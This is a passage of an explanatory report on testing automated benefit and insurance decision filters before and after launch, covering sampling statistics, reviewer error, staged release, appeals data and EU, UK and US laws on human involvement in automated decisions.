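In a parallel run, the filter decides every incoming case as if it were working alone, but the agency only stores these decisions. Reviewers work as before, without seeing the filter's decisions. The filter needs the settings planned for unreviewed use, including a stricter threshold, so that the agency tests the system it intends to launch.

The team first investigates the cases where the filter and the reviewers disagree. It also needs a sample of cases where they agree, since both may have relied on the same faulty record. A month may be long enough to estimate the overall error rate but too short to estimate the rate for small groups. The strict filter from the earlier example would wrongly act on about 83 people a month. If a group makes up 2% of claimants, probably one or two of those 83 people would belong to it, which is too few to tell whether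 the filter treats that group worse.

Nobody receives a letter during a parallel run, so the run cannot show how many people would overlook one. Overlooked letters were one of the main dangers in Michigan, where the software counted a missing reply as fraud. An agency has to test its letters and deadlines in a small live trial, at first without penalising anyone who fails to reply.

### Sampling the discards

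A random sample of 1,000 flags is enough to estimate the filter's precision to within about 2.4 percentage points. Estimating how many true cases the filter discards requires a far larger sample, because they are rare among the discards. At the invented agency, only 500 of the 975,600 discarded cases, about one in 1,950, are true.

If a share $p$ of the discards are missed cases, a random sample of $n$ discards contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

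$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last two columns apply it to the invented agency, for a sample that turns up no missed case:

| Discards sampled | Missed cases expected in the sample | Chance of finding none | Upper bound on all missed cases | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
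| 300 | 0.15 | 86% | 9,756 | 32% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 21% | 976 | 82% |
| 30,000 | 15 | Almost zero | 98 | 98% |

If the agency checks 3,000 files, it has about a one-in-five chance of finding no missed cases, and finding none would still be consistent with nearly twice as many as there actually are. Even with 30,000 files, the estimate could easily be 50% too high or too low. Estimating the number to within 20% would take about 187,000 files, which would cost £3.7 million at £20 each.

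In the literature review by Mughal and Bilal, the sample of 207 discards contained one missed record. Even if it had contained none, the rule would have allowed for about 27 missed records among the discards nobody re-read. They used the small sample well by drawing it in proportion to how often the model gave each reason for exclusion, so every common reason was checked.

An agency can find more missed cases by sampling where they are likely to be. Suppose 400 of the 500 missed cases are among the 20,000 discards with the highest scores. If the agency checks 2,000 of these, it should find about 40, which implies a total of roughly 280 to 520 in that band. But if it has only 1,000 checks left for the other 955,600 discards and finds no missed cases, there could still be almost 2,900 among them. Targeted sampling finds missed cases that scored just below the cutoff, but the agency needs a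 large random sample to measure how often the filter gives low scores to cases it should have kept.

### Checking the checkers

The people who check the sample also make mistakes, and when missed cases are rare, false reports can outnumber real ones. If the checkers wrongly confirm 5% of innocent cases, as the invented agency's reviewers do, they will report about 150 missed cases in a sample of 3,000 that contains only one or two. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree would still leave seven or eight false reports. The agency therefore has to investigate every apparent miss fully, for instance by asking the person for documents, before counting it.

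Mixing flags and discards keeps the checkers from knowing which is which, but it also makes true cases rarer. True cases make up less than 5% of a mixture of 1,000 flags and 3,000 discards, compared with 18% of the shortlist, so the checkers will probably overlook more of them. Planting files with known answers in the mixture makes it possible to measure how many they miss.

Agreement between two checkers can also look better than it is. Two checkers who each picked 5% of the files at random would still agree on 90.5% of them. Mughal and Bilal agreed on 90.4% of their records, but they also reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, so their judgments were far from random.

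### Staged release and permanent checks

After these tests, the agency can let the filter act alone on a small number of cases. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit programme with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week, and a cap like this limits the harm while the results come in. Before the first case, the agency should write down which result will stop the release and who has authority to stop it.

An agency can detect a large problem even with a small first stage. Suppose it stops if at least 50 of its first 100 actions prove wrong. If the true error rate were 39%, as in HMRC's pilot, it would stop less than 2% of the time. If the rate were 59%, as in the rollout, it would stop about 97% of the time. Few agencies should accept a 39% error rate, but the same calculation works for lower rates. If the agency repeated the check on 20 batches with a true rate of 39%, the chance of at least one needless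 stop would rise to more than one in four. Some delay is usually worth accepting to avoid an unnoticed fault that could affect thousands of people.

Once the filter works alone, a random share of its flags should still go to a reviewer before the agency acts. The strict filter flags only about 3,500 cases a year, so the share has to be fairly large. One in five would give reviewers about 58 flags a month. They would notice within a month if the proportion of false flags jumped from 28% to 60%, but a drift of a few percentage points would take at least a year to detect. Because the reviewed flags are chosen at random, comparing reviewed and unreviewed flags directly measures the effect of review. Continuing some reviews also keeps experienced reviewers available if the software fails.

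### Why appeals are a poor substitute

Counting appeals and complaints costs an organisation nothing extra, but it can miss most errors because most people never contest a decision. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports figures from the health research organisation KFF, cited by Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law. American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. If 10% of the denials were wrong, appeals would have exposed only about 2% of the mistakes, even if every appeal had succeeded.

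With so low a figure, appeals provide very little evidence about the other 99.8% of those denials. People may not know that they can appeal, may find it too much work, or may never have received the decision. Many of the denials may also have been correct or concerned small sums, so the figure doesn't prove that people gave up valid claims.

Appeal results also come late. Suppose the invented agency dismisses its reviewers but keeps the broad filter, and appeals take six months. Its monthly actions rise from about 420 to 2,030, but for the first six months the appeals being decided still concern the old, reviewed cases. With the appeal rates assumed earlier, successful appeals would fall from 1.7% of the month's actions to less than 0.4%. A manager who watched only the appeals would conclude that errors had become rarer, even though the share of wrong actions would have risen from 20% to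 82% over the same period.

Appeals are still useful for discovering what kinds of mistakes occur, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate.

### European law: a human by default

A parallel run has no direct effect on the people whose cases it covers, so the rules on automated decisions mostly matter from the first live stage. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this right as a general prohibition that applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it.

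Article 22 of the GDPR requires human involvement by default, with exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. The introduction to the GDPR gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. Under each exception, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not specify how competent the human must be.

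The judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could evade Article 22 by splitting the work, and the customer could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker, and the bank does not know how the score was calculated.

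SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, so the ruling does not settle how Article 22 applies when the filter and the reviewers belong to the same organisation. The reasoning could well apply there too if the reviewers confirm nearly every flag. An agency whose reviewers reject 79% of flags, as in the invented example, would have a much stronger case that people make its decisions. The CJEU set no percentage at which a score becomes decisive.

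### The postponed AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR on competence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, recognise automation bias and override the output. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require these people to approve each decision.

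These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. It also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

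The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place, so Article 22 still applies during the delay. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight duties would not apply to purely military targeting software.

### The UK: a route to a human

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to make significant decisions using software alone. They must inform people about such decisions, let them make their case and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention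 on request. Most people therefore get human intervention only if they ask for it, which may be after the decision has already affected them.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A decision that relies on such data needs meaningful human involvement unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless a contract or law provides a basis for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts.

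Police and intelligence services have looser rules. To protect an investigation, for instance, the police may act on an automated decision without the usual safeguards if a person reconsiders it as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so even nominal review could keep a decision out of that category.

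### American insurance law: a competent human

US states have been more demanding about insurers that refuse medical care. AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, but the law does not stop it from approving a request.

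The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which is only a few sentences long and has been in effect since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version banned the use of AI for denials. The enacted text never mentions AI, which arguably makes it stronger, because an insurer could not escape it by arguing that its software was too simple to count as AI, as Cigna did about its batch denials. Unlike California, Arizona does not explicitly require the doctor to know the relevant specialty.

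Other states have followed. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven new laws that year, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four of them. Iowa lets AI do the initial review but requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer for denials, and the insurer must attest to that person's qualifications. Washington requires a licensed professional. Similar rules in Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027.

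| Law | What it requires for the decisions it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human by default, or a route to one under the exceptions | In force |
| EU AI Act | A competent human to oversee high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A route to a human, with stricter rules for sensitive data | In force |
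| California SB 1120 | A competent human for denials on medical grounds | In force |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A competent human, the medical director, for the same kind of denial | In force |

The state laws cover fewer people than their wording suggests. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most workers insured through their employer, from state insurance rules. The laws also tend to leave out administrative denials, such as those made because a plan excludes the treatment. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state laws on AI, but it is unclear whether that would include these.

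### Few laws require measurement

Most of these laws regulate who decides but don't address how often that person is wrong. California requires insurers to review their software periodically and revise it to maximise accuracy, but sets no method or minimum standard. Washington requires insurers to report what percentage of their prior authorisation denials involved AI. That figure shows how widely insurers use the software, but a regulator would learn more from the percentage of proposed denials that reviewers rejected.

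Arizona's law would forbid a medical director from signing a list of denials without reading it. The law does not require insurers to record how long each review took or how often the director disagreed with the software, and a violation would be hard to prove without those records.
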